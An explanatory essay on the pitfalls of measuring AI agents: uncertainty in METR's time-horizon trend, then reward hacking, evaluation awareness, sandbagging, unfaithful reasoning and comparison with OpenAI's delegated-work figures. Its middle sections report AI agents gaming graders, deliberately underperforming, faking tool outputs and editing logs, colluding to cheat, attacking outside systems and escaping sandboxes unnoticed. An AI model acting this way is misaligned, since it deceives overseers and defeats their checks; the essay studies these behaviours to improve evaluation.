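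Still, nearly all of these alternatives stayed inside the intervals METR had already published, which account for uncertainty about which tasks are in the suite. That uncertainty is often a factor of two in each direction, and more runs of the same tasks don't reduce it much. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all passes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%. A sixth run of a task that an agent has already passed five times adds little information, whereas a new task could add a lot.

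### Errors in the human times

METR's fit treats each human time as exact, although it is estimated from a few people's attempts or, for some tasks, only by an expert. The March 2026 note compares repeated attempts at the same task and finds that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of the task's underlying length. Taking the geometric mean of four successful attempts would narrow that to roughly a factor of 1.6. Of the expert estimates, 80% fall within a factor of 4.

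Errors of this kind don't cancel out. If twenty tasks each actually take eight hours, and an expert estimates their lengths with the typical amount of error, about five will be listed at more than 16 hours. An agent that passes those five will seem to handle 16-hour tasks. The longest tasks in any noisy list are therefore likely to be overestimates, and they have the most influence on the measured horizons of the strongest models. METR tried to estimate the effect by adding extra noise to the times, observing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. On average this lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25 to 40%. The method is rough, since adding noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. A cruder check, which capped every task at 8 hours, lowered the horizons of recent models by only 10 to 15%.

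Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect, lowering the estimated horizons. In the earlier example, the person who gave up after four hours would have needed at least that long to finish. Including four hours in the geometric mean raises the task's human time from 60 to 85 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, finds that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Carrying the uncertainty in human times through the calculation widens the intervals by 14%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

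Correcting for noise and correcting for failed attempts are both defensible, and they move the horizon in opposite directions by about a third each. Nobody has shown which correction matters more, so a reported horizon of "12 hours" is probably best read as somewhere between 5 and 30 hours.

The doubling time is a different matter. In every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, it changed by less than 10%. The reason is simple algebra. If every human time is too low by a factor c, every horizon is too low by the same factor, and

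log2(c × h) = log2 c + log2 h

If the true task times are all c times the recorded ones, the line on the chart shifts up by log2 c and its slope doesn't change. Only an error that grows with task length can change the slope, and even then the effect is modest. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-minute tasks but fall steadily further below the true times as tasks get longer, so that a task recorded as 16 hours really takes 32. Sixteen hours is 9.9 doublings of a minute, and 32 hours is 10.9. Every period of growth then contains 10% more doublings than METR counted, so a doubling time of 131 days becomes 119.

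ErnestScribbler describes one possible error of this kind that METR's public data can't rule out. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

The trend is more sensitive to the choice of tasks than to the human times. Changing the suite in January 2026 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, a larger change than any of ErnestScribbler's adjustments to the human times produced. But no reanalysis so far has eliminated the growth. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the growth, and they point out that release dates play no part in the fit, so the pattern isn't built into the method.

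*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing agents with people's own success rate at each task length instead of a fixed 50% threshold. People completed only a little over 20% of METR's 12-hour tasks, so an agent that completed 30% would outperform them while still falling far below 50%. By this standard, the essay estimates that agents will reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 to 2027, with substantial uncertainty. METR plays down its human success rates because participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. A contractor who stops after three hours may have been able to finish. The comparison is fair in principle, but with these data it probably makes agents look better than they are.

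### Why the longest tasks are the weakest part of the scale

All of these problems get worse as tasks get longer, most obviously the problem of timing people. If METR wants three successful attempts at a 40-hour task and people succeed half the time, it needs six attempts, or 240 hours of skilled work. Thirty such tasks would take 7,200 hours, about four years of one person's working time, and the success rates above suggest that half is optimistic. It isn't surprising, then, that the longest tasks, which matter most for new models, have the fewest human timings. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26.

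There are also few long tasks, so individual ones strongly affect the estimate. shash42's essay makes this point under the heading "14 prompts ruled AI discourse in 2025". METR's March note shows the effect in the larger suite, where about 15% of the tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of RE-Bench. On one of those tasks, training a small chat model, the previous Opus had failed every run and Opus 4.6 passed every run.

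The improvement is probably real, although a result like that raises the suspicion that the developer trained on the public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. But the improvement may be narrow, because the suite has only a handful of long tasks, and a model that is unusually good at one type of problem can appear to be better at longer work in general. shash42 adds that the topics of all the tasks are public, so a developer could raise its models' horizons by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to.

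Adding longer tasks, as METR did in November, extends the scale but doesn't guarantee that it stays even. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line beyond the 30 hours their data covered. There might be another flat stretch between one day and one week, for instance if week-long tasks are mostly day-long tasks with more routine work. In that case, a model could go from a 12-hour to a 40-hour horizon with only a small gain in ability. If the curve were steep there, the same jump would take a very large gain. Checking this requires plotting each task's estimated difficulty against the time it takes humans, with enough long tasks to show the shape of the curve.

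Longer tasks are also harder to grade. In moving to Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because a description was confusing, an agent could easily cheat, or the scoring program had errors. A longer task gives more room for each of these problems, and even a few faulty tasks can shift a 50% horizon. If an agent would complete 55% of week-long tasks, but one in ten has a fault that makes it impossible to pass, the measured success rate is 0.9 × 55%, or 49.5%. The measured horizon is then just under a week instead of well over. Loopholes in the grader can make the measured horizon too long.

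METR's method also limits which long tasks the suite can include, since it requires instructions that a stranger can follow and a result that a program can score. Many one-hour jobs meet both conditions, but few week-long jobs do, because most depend on other people, knowledge of the project, or someone's view of whether the work is good. The week-long tasks that can be scored automatically are therefore an unusual sample of week-long work.

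## Why trained systems can make a process measurement misleading

The airline's booking software is a designed system. Programmers wrote its procedures, so an auditor can read the code to find out whether it checks a ticket before paying a refund. Programmers also wrote the agent's scaffold, but nobody wrote the procedures of the model inside it. Training adjusted billions of numbers, first to make the model predict human text and then to make it earn more reward. The reward usually depended on results, such as code that passes its tests, and sometimes on steps that a person or another model rated as good.

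An evaluator therefore has to infer the agent's procedures from what it does, and behaviour on one task can be a poor guide to behaviour on a similar one. For example, GPT-5 reliably passes some METR tasks and reliably fails others of similar length. Conduct can vary just as much, so an evaluator who runs only one test may wrongly conclude that a problem has been solved. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, compared OpenAI's model o3 late in one stage of its training with the version OpenAI released. In a test that pushed the model to falsify a log, its rate of misconduct fell from 95.2% in the earlier version to 0.7% in the released one. In a test where a high score would count against the model, the rate rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

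### Satisfying the grader

Reward hacking means satisfying the grader without doing the task as intended. Training can teach it by accident, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, including exploiting gaps in the tests. Agents also have more opportunities to cheat than systems that only answer questions. CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards institute NIST, points out that an agent able to run code has many unintended ways to solve a task.

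In December 2025, CAISI reported two kinds of cheating in its own logs. In *solution contamination*, the agent obtains the answer, for example by downloading a newer version of the program it is supposed to fix. In *grader gaming*, it exploits a gap in the scoring, for example by disabling the checks in a program. Contamination produced successful solutions in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs and at least 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs. Kirgis and colleagues note that in 2025 METR found agents that changed the evaluation code so that it always reported success.

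The newest rates of cheating are higher. At least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR report. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models on computer-security tasks in July 2026, and that all five tried to cheat.

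CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all logs, while METR's 16% is a share of successes on long tasks, so the gap between them doesn't show that cheating became fifty times as common. If an agent cheats its way to a pass in 2% of runs, however long the task, and passes 78% of short tasks honestly, cheating accounts for 2 of every 80 successes on short tasks, or 2.5%. If it passes only 10% of long tasks honestly, cheating accounts for 2 of every 12, or 17%. Even a constant rate of cheating would therefore distort results most on the longest tasks.

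METR (2026) ran into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its standard scaffold. The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
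| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting a cheat as a failure understates the agent's ability if it could have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success credits the agent for a skill the task wasn't meant to measure. Excluding cheating runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

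Suppose that in 100 runs an agent succeeds honestly in 50, succeeds by cheating in 20 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 50% if the cheating runs count as failures, 70% if they count as successes and 62.5% (50 of 80) if they are excluded. If the evaluator closed the loophole and nothing else changed, the rate would be somewhere from 50% to 70%, depending on how many of the 20 runs the agent could complete honestly. The evaluator could find out by rerunning those tasks without the loophole.

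*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports on METR's investigation of a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. METR found that agents that attacked another company's systems seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading the successful runs works better, and CAISI found that its automated reviewer spotted shortcuts more reliably when it also had the intended solution. An evaluator can also include a few impossible tasks, since an agent can pass them only by cheating. These tasks need strong isolation, because when AISI once set one by mistake, the agent ran code on an outside service to try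 to reach AISI's evaluation systems.

### Recognising the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test. AISI's researchers tracked this and other properties that affect how well people can monitor agents. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. The article also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

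A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave normally. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. The tests were long tasks in which the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results a great deal, improving them if the stated purpose was correct and worsening them if it was wrong.

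A wrong guess about the test's purpose could explain this. If the airline agent assumes that a test measures helpfulness, it may grant a forbidden refund that it would refuse a real customer. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose, which fits this explanation.

Other experiments found that awareness of being tested improved behaviour. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts agents to cheat and added one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days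 and covered one task, and peralice calls it tentative.

That result doesn't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding that announcing a test changes little, because peralice's line also specified that behaviour was under test, which is close to stating the purpose. Evaluation awareness can therefore bias results in either direction, depending partly on whether the model correctly guesses what the evaluator wants.

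Long tests give more clues. If each step has a probability q of showing the agent something that looks artificial, the chance of at least one clue in T steps is

P(clue) = 1 − (1 − q)^T

If each step has a 1% chance (q) of giving the agent a clue that it is being tested, the chance of at least one clue is 6% in a six-step booking change, 63% in a 100-step task and 95% in a 300-step task. The clue might be a customer who replies instantly at three in the morning, or a database that nobody else ever changes. An agent that becomes suspicious at step 40 may behave differently from then on, so the later part of its trajectory may be less typical than the beginning.

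Some clues that a model is being tested also occur in real work. A comment on *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, an OpenAI research post, mentions tool errors and files that have changed since the model last looked at them. This complicates recovery tests, because the evaluator creates these same surprises. A poor recovery rate might reflect how the agent behaves when it suspects a trick, rather than its ability to recover. Adding an equally surprising but harmless event to a clean run, such as a change to a file that doesn't matter to the task, would help to separate the two.

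Counting how often a model mentions being tested is only a partial check on whether it recognises tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. The newer model may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without saying so.

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity for unstated awareness of being tested. Anthropic's automated review tied awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

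To check whether a system behaves differently when it is being tested, an evaluator can run the same task with different statements of its purpose, or compare test results with behaviour in real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* takes real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has the new model continue them. This should remove many clues that the model is being tested, though a replay can't fully reproduce a database that responds to new actions.

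### Underperforming on purpose

A model that recognises a test might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which o3 reasoned that scoring too well in physics would bring a penalty and concluded, "So we should intentionally answer incorrectly". Sandbagging is especially worrying in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a low score reassures people.

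Evidence that models deliberately underperform unprompted is limited. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises an AISI report from December 2025, which found that models could underperform when prompted but gave no evidence that they did so spontaneously. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes, partly from an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning, that the model was probably not underperforming strategically.

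Models are also not always good at gaming tests. Forkast, a news site, reports on a sandbagging test of GPT-5.6 Sol by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In about 70% of the samples in which the model tried to game the test, it was completely wrong about what the test measured.

Better elicitation may not help if the model is avoiding success, but an evaluator can reverse the incentive. Schoen and Nitishinskaya gave o3 the same questions under two conditions. In one, a score above a threshold would block the model's release, and in the other, a score below it would. During training, reasoning about the evaluation increased only in the first condition, where the model had a reason to underperform. If an agent scored 80% when a low score would block release and 65% when a high score would, the 15-point gap would be evidence of sandbagging, if there were enough runs to rule out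 chance.

Deliberate failures are harder to spot in long tasks, because choosing the wrong fare class at step 12 of a 200-step booking task looks like an ordinary mistake. Evaluators can look for patterns across tasks, such as the agent making the mistake only on tasks where the result has consequences.

### When written reasoning does real work

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its action. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before writing each token. If a problem needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so its answer depends on the text. The model can make simpler decisions without relying on the text, and its written reasoning may then be only a plausible explanation.

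AISI's tests give a rough idea of how much a model can work out without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网 reports. The previous limit was about 6 minutes. An AI airline agent could easily decide whether to open a reservation without writing anything, but it probably couldn't assign seats to 150 passengers that way. Its notes on the seating plan are therefore better evidence of how it worked than its notes on the reservation. As models improve, they will be able to do more steps without writing.

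Longer reasoning also helps the reader because it is harder for a model to keep content out of it. When AISI told models to omit specified content from their reasoning, recent models did so better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions, so it isn't known how often models omit content in ordinary use.

An evaluator can directly test whether reasoning matters by changing it and seeing whether the action changes. Suppose the airline agent writes, "This is basic economy, so I must decline." The evaluator replaces "basic" with "ordinary" and lets the run continue. If the agent now moves the booking, the sentence affected its decision. If it still declines, the sentence may have had no effect, or the agent may have reread the reservation. Removing the sentence, or changing the reservation as well, would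 help distinguish these two explanations.

Researchers have found both kinds of result. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe 2025 experiments in which o3 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task looked like a test of alignment, and these statements causally affected how often it misbehaved.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) studied a model that had tried to attack real people's software during an AISI evaluation. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

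The reasoning may also omit the step that matters. In AISI's study of cheating, models often wrote nothing about the action that broke the rules. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote about it, because it decides for each action how much reasoning to write, if any. Other models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Richardson and colleagues cite evidence that larger models' reasoning can be less faithful than that of smaller models, and they expect faithfulness to depend largely on how developers train a model.

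### Why actions are firmer evidence

A booking system can independently record that the airline agent opened a reservation, but the agent's own statement that it did so is only text from the model under test. In one of peralice's tasks, Fable 5.2 described its solution with slightly different numbers from those in its code. The grader had marked these runs as cheating, and peralice at first believed the model and suspected a bug in the grader, but the code showed that the grader was right.

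For the same reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that everything is simulated. We know the model took the harmful action, but its stated belief may have had little influence on that action.

Action records are also limited because they don't show intent, and a skilled agent can make a forbidden action look routine. AISI had models try to escape a simulated *sandbox*, an enclosed environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions.

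Agents can also make a log misleading. In the OpenAI evaluation, Greenblatt and his colleagues found that agents had deliberately faked tool outputs in over 7% of the transcripts they examined, though all the fakes they saw were obvious tests. Agents also edited some logs they could access, but the transcripts didn't come from those logs. The safest action record is therefore one that the environment writes and the agent can't alter.

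### Rewarding steps that look good

If developers reward good-looking steps during training, the model learns to produce whatever the grader sees as a good step. Sometimes that means doing the work better, but often there is a cheaper way. Suppose a judge reads the airline agent's messages and rewards the sentence "I have checked the fare class". Writing it takes a few tokens. Actually checking takes an extra step and sometimes forces the agent to turn the customer down. The results over 100 runs might change like this:

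| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs with the sentence | 50 | 100 |
| Runs with the sentence and a real lookup | 48 | 55 |
| Share of the sentences that are true | 96% | 55% |

Training doubles the judge's score, but only a few more runs include a lookup. The sentence was good evidence before training that the agent had checked, but afterwards it is hardly better than chance.

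Process rewards can still be useful. Uesato and colleagues found that training on graded steps made faulty reasoning behind correct mathematics answers much rarer. In algebra, the written step is the work, so a competent grader can check it directly. But a grader who reads only the text can't verify a claim to have opened a reservation, because that action would have happened outside the text.

Process measurements are harder to interpret when training removes signs of bad behaviour. In the log-falsification test, o3's misconduct had almost disappeared by release, and its reasoning about graders and oversight had fallen from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model now behaves well for the right reasons or has only stopped writing down its other reasons. They warn that training against the chain of thought, or against tools that read a model's internal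 activity, may teach the model to avoid detection.

METR treats GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misconduct as partly reassuring, because OpenAI had refrained from training against the chain of thought and the misconduct was visible. If future models showed much less of it, METR could become more worried. This is a reasonable warning against trusting clean records, but visible misconduct would also fall if training had made models behave better. To tell whether misconduct has been reduced or only hidden, an evaluator needs evidence that hasn't been shaped by training.

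A measure can also enter training indirectly. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that developers may turn misconduct they catch in real use into new tests, then improve the model until it passes them. The evaluator should ask which graders and tests the developer used, and keep some graders and tests private. Comparing a claimed step with the action record across versions of a model also helps. If claims of checking rise much faster than lookups, the model's text is no longer a useful measure of checking.

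Rewarding the lookup itself is safer, but the agent may still learn to open every reservation and ignore what it finds. Changing the fare class would reveal this, because an agent that uses the information should then act differently.

### Refusals, memory and leaked answers

Training also teaches models to refuse some requests. Most graders score a refusal as a failure, even though refusing doesn't show that the agent lacks the ability.

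Refusals can greatly change a headline number. The 45% for Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox test excludes refusals, which made up 64% of its runs. It therefore attempted an escape in 36% of runs and got out unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.45 × 0.36). The 45% is closer to its ability when it tries, and the 16% is closer to how often it would escape unnoticed under the same conditions. An evaluator should report both and, for a claim about ability, try to get a version of the model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol for its evaluation.

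Memory kept between runs usually raises the score. Suppose an agent with no notes passes a task 30% of the time, but after its first success it saves the solution for later runs to read. Its chance of passing run i is then 1 − 0.7^i. The pass rate averages about 73% over eight runs, though a fresh agent would still pass only 30% of the time. Comparing early runs with late ones would expose the problem, since the pass rate rises from 30% on the first run to 94% on the eighth. If the airline's own agent will keep notes, the test should allow them too, but the evaluator should report a curve over runs instead of treating the runs as independent.

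Separate agents can also share information. In the OpenAI evaluation, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat. Ten passes that depend on one shared answer are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

Answers can also reach an agent through its training data or the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to a web research test had leaked into papers, blog posts and public code discussions, where an agent could find them during the test. In some cases, Opus 4.6 identified which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

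Keeping tasks private reduces this risk, as does changing a known task so that the leaked answer is wrong. But secrecy can also keep the intended solutions from reviewers, who catch more cheating when they have them. CAISI suggests that benchmark developers could share those solutions only on request.

| Problem | Usual direction of bias | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uneven competence | Either way | Test many variants of each task and report results for each type |
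| Reward hacking | Too high, or too low if cheats count as failures | Read successful runs with the intended solution at hand; close the loophole and rerun |
| Evaluation awareness | Either way | Vary the stated purpose of the test; compare with real use |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | Reverse the incentive and compare scores |
| Unfaithful reasoning | Either way; often makes the process look sounder than it was | Edit the reasoning and see whether the action changes; compare claims with action records |
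| Process grades used in training | Process score too high; signs of misconduct too rare | Use private graders; compare claimed steps with recorded ones across model versions |
| Refusals | Too low for ability | Count them separately; test a version with fewer safeguards |
| Memory kept between runs | Usually too high | Clear notes and shared storage; compare early runs with late ones |
| Exposure to test material | Too high | Use private tasks; change details so that leaked answers are wrong |

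## Comparing test results with long-running real work

Even with private tasks, a sound grader and no memory between runs, the airline's test can be misleading if real customers ask for different things than the simulated ones did. The remaining check is to compare the test with the work people actually give the agent.

The evaluator starts with a sample of real requests. For each one, someone records the type of request, how long a skilled person would need, whether anybody stepped in, and the outcome. The evaluator then checks whether the test results would have predicted those outcomes.

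The prediction has to use the real mix of requests. Suppose the agent passed 96% of tests with permitted changes, 90% with forbidden changes and 60% with a failing tool, an average of 82%. In its first month with customers, it handles 78% of requests correctly. The two averages look close. But 80% of the real requests are permitted changes, 15% are forbidden ones and 5% run into a failing tool, so the test predicts

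0.80 × 96% + 0.15 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 93%

The gap to explain is therefore 15 points and not 4.

Missing context is one likely cause. A test task includes all the information the agent needs, but a real customer who asks for "the flight we discussed" assumes that the agent knows about yesterday's phone call. Goals also change. A customer who hears about the $64 extra fare may decide to keep the morning flight, and a researcher who sees the first result of an experiment may want a different experiment. The evaluator has to decide whether the agent failed the original task or the task no longer applied. Real work also involves other people, such as a supervisor who takes two days to approve a refund.

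Programs cannot check some important qualities of real work, such as whether an experiment was worth running. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can verify answers, and warned that progress on other work may not have accelerated in the same way. Developers train models on tasks that a program can grade, and evaluators build tests from the same kind of task, so tests can easily leave out the work on which models have improved least.

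### OpenAI's figures on delegated work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives detailed figures on what happens when the company's researchers delegate work to agents, grouped into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs are agent usage, its cost relative to human labour, and where researchers spend their time. The process measures cover research activity and the researchers' own views of AI. The outputs are lines of code changed, experiments run, and a score called OpenAI ECI. This grouping is useful because an increase at one stage may not lead to an increase at the next. For example, agents can run for longer without producing more experiments, and more experiments may not produce a better model.

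Delegated tasks have no answer key, so OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each one had succeeded, as described in an earlier report on the same subject, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). The agent judged only tasks with evidence of the true outcome, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need.

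The November figures use an updated method and count the tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Delegated work | Earlier success without intervention | Latest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
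| Monitoring training runs for problems | | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | | 25% (August to mid-October) |

The summary of Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), a news article, misreads the 25% as meaning that agents "fail 75%" of such coding tasks. A task that an agent finished after one correction from a researcher isn't an unaided success, but most people wouldn't call it a failure either.

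Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks. Agents finish 40 alone and 25 with help, 15 fail, and the outcome of 20 is unclear. Excluding the unclear cases, the unaided success rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%, and the success rate with or without help is 65 out of 80, or 81%. Including them, the unaided rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

OpenAI's figures suggest that human help matters a great deal. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% of these tasks that agents completed alone were less than half of all successes, so the total success rate, with or without help, was above 70%. The two reports used different methods, so this is only a rough estimate.

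The classifier's mistakes would also affect the trend. Suppose it recognises 90% of unaided successes and wrongly counts 10% of all other tasks as unaided successes. Correcting for these errors changes 23% to (23 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 16%, and 46% to 45%. The success rate would then have nearly tripled since March, rather than doubled as in the raw figures.

Errors in the estimated human time put some tasks in the wrong band. METR's expert estimates were within a factor of 4 of a task's underlying length in 80% of cases. If OpenAI's estimates are equally rough, only about a quarter of the tasks whose true length is in the middle of the two-to-four-hour band would be placed in it. The rest would be spread over shorter and longer bands, which would make success seem to depend less on length than it does.

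### People choose what to delegate

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not be due to improved capability alone. For example, researchers who find that agents are good at monitoring training runs may assign them more of that work.

Here is how large the effect could be. Suppose that in March, 80% of delegated tasks were difficult coding, where the agents succeeded 15% of the time, and 20% were monitoring, where they succeeded 55% of the time. By October only 40% were coding, with a success rate of 25%, and 60% were monitoring, with a success rate of 60%. Then

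March: 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 55% = 23%

October: 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 60% = 46%

October's success rates with March's mix: 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 60% = 32%

Agents improved by 9 points on the original mix of tasks, and the other 14 points came from researchers choosing more suitable ones. A company that publishes success rates by kind of work should also publish how common each kind was, so that readers can separate the two effects.

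The actual bias could be in either direction. The September report found that researchers were using agents notably more for monitoring runs, which would raise the average, but also that they were delegating higher-level and longer tasks, which would lower it. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote, so the success rates provide almost no evidence about planning.

Delegated work also differs from the work people did before they had agents. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' spending on AI, found that they often used coding agents for unfamiliar code or for tasks they would otherwise have put off. If nobody would have started a four-hour task without an agent, having the agent do it doesn't save four hours of work.

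Published success stories are an even more selective sample. METR (2026) notes many reports of AI contributing to difficult optimisation problems, but says the results are hard to generalise because reporting is biased towards successes.

An evaluator can avoid most of this bias by drawing tasks at random from a team's to-do list before anyone has decided who will do them. The evaluator can also save a set of delegated tasks, along with the files as they were at the time, and rerun them with each new model. This keeps the mix of tasks fixed, but the evaluator can't reproduce the help of a colleague who answered a question partway through.

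### Benchmark horizons and internal horizons

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's figures, and similar ones from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, with benchmark-based horizons at an 80% success rate. For the same models, Naam finds that the benchmark horizon is 33 times the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times the internal one at Google. For the leading model of 1 September, he puts the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Dividing by those ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

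Naam concludes that the famous charts badly mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. He attributes this partly to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a program can mark. He doesn't blame the charts' makers, who had no data on real work when they began.

The 12 minutes looks odd beside a success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours. Most of the difference comes from the 80% threshold. A straight line in log-odds, the form METR uses for its horizons, can be drawn through OpenAI's two bands by placing each at its geometric middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours):

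| | March | October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These estimates are rough because each line is based on only two points and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest task in either band. Still, the October figure is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. The table also shows that his claim about slow progress depends heavily on the threshold. The horizon hardly changed in seven months at the 80% threshold, but at 50% it doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the roughly four months in METR's benchmark trend.

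Naam lists three objections to his argument: that he may have chosen the wrong benchmark measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he looked at, and that some real tasks are impossible. Another objection is that OpenAI and METR mean different things by success.

Naam extrapolates his benchmark horizons by converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the horizon METR would be expected to find. METR's November measurement for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours at 50% success. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier for METR's curve, that corresponds to about 8 hours at 80% success, less than a third of Naam's 26.7 hours. Replacing his figure with 8 hours lowers the ratio for OpenAI from 133 to about 40, so this objection removes the largest ratios but still leaves a wide gap.

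Anthropic's possible lead matters for the same ratios, because they compare the best model anywhere with work done at two particular companies. It doesn't affect the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare like with like.

Impossible tasks have a large effect on the 80% horizon. A researcher may ask an agent to fix an error in someone else's locked system, or to make an unworkable idea work. If 20% of delegated tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can't complete more than 80%, and an agent that occasionally fails possible tasks of every length has an 80% horizon of zero. If 19% are impossible, an agent has to complete 80 of the 81 possible tasks in every 100, or 98.8% of them, to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, tasks have to be about 32 times shorter for an agent to complete 98.8% of them than to complete 80%. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore produce a ratio like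 Naam's without any difference in the agent's ability. It would also hold down the 80% horizon while the 50% horizon grew, as in the table.

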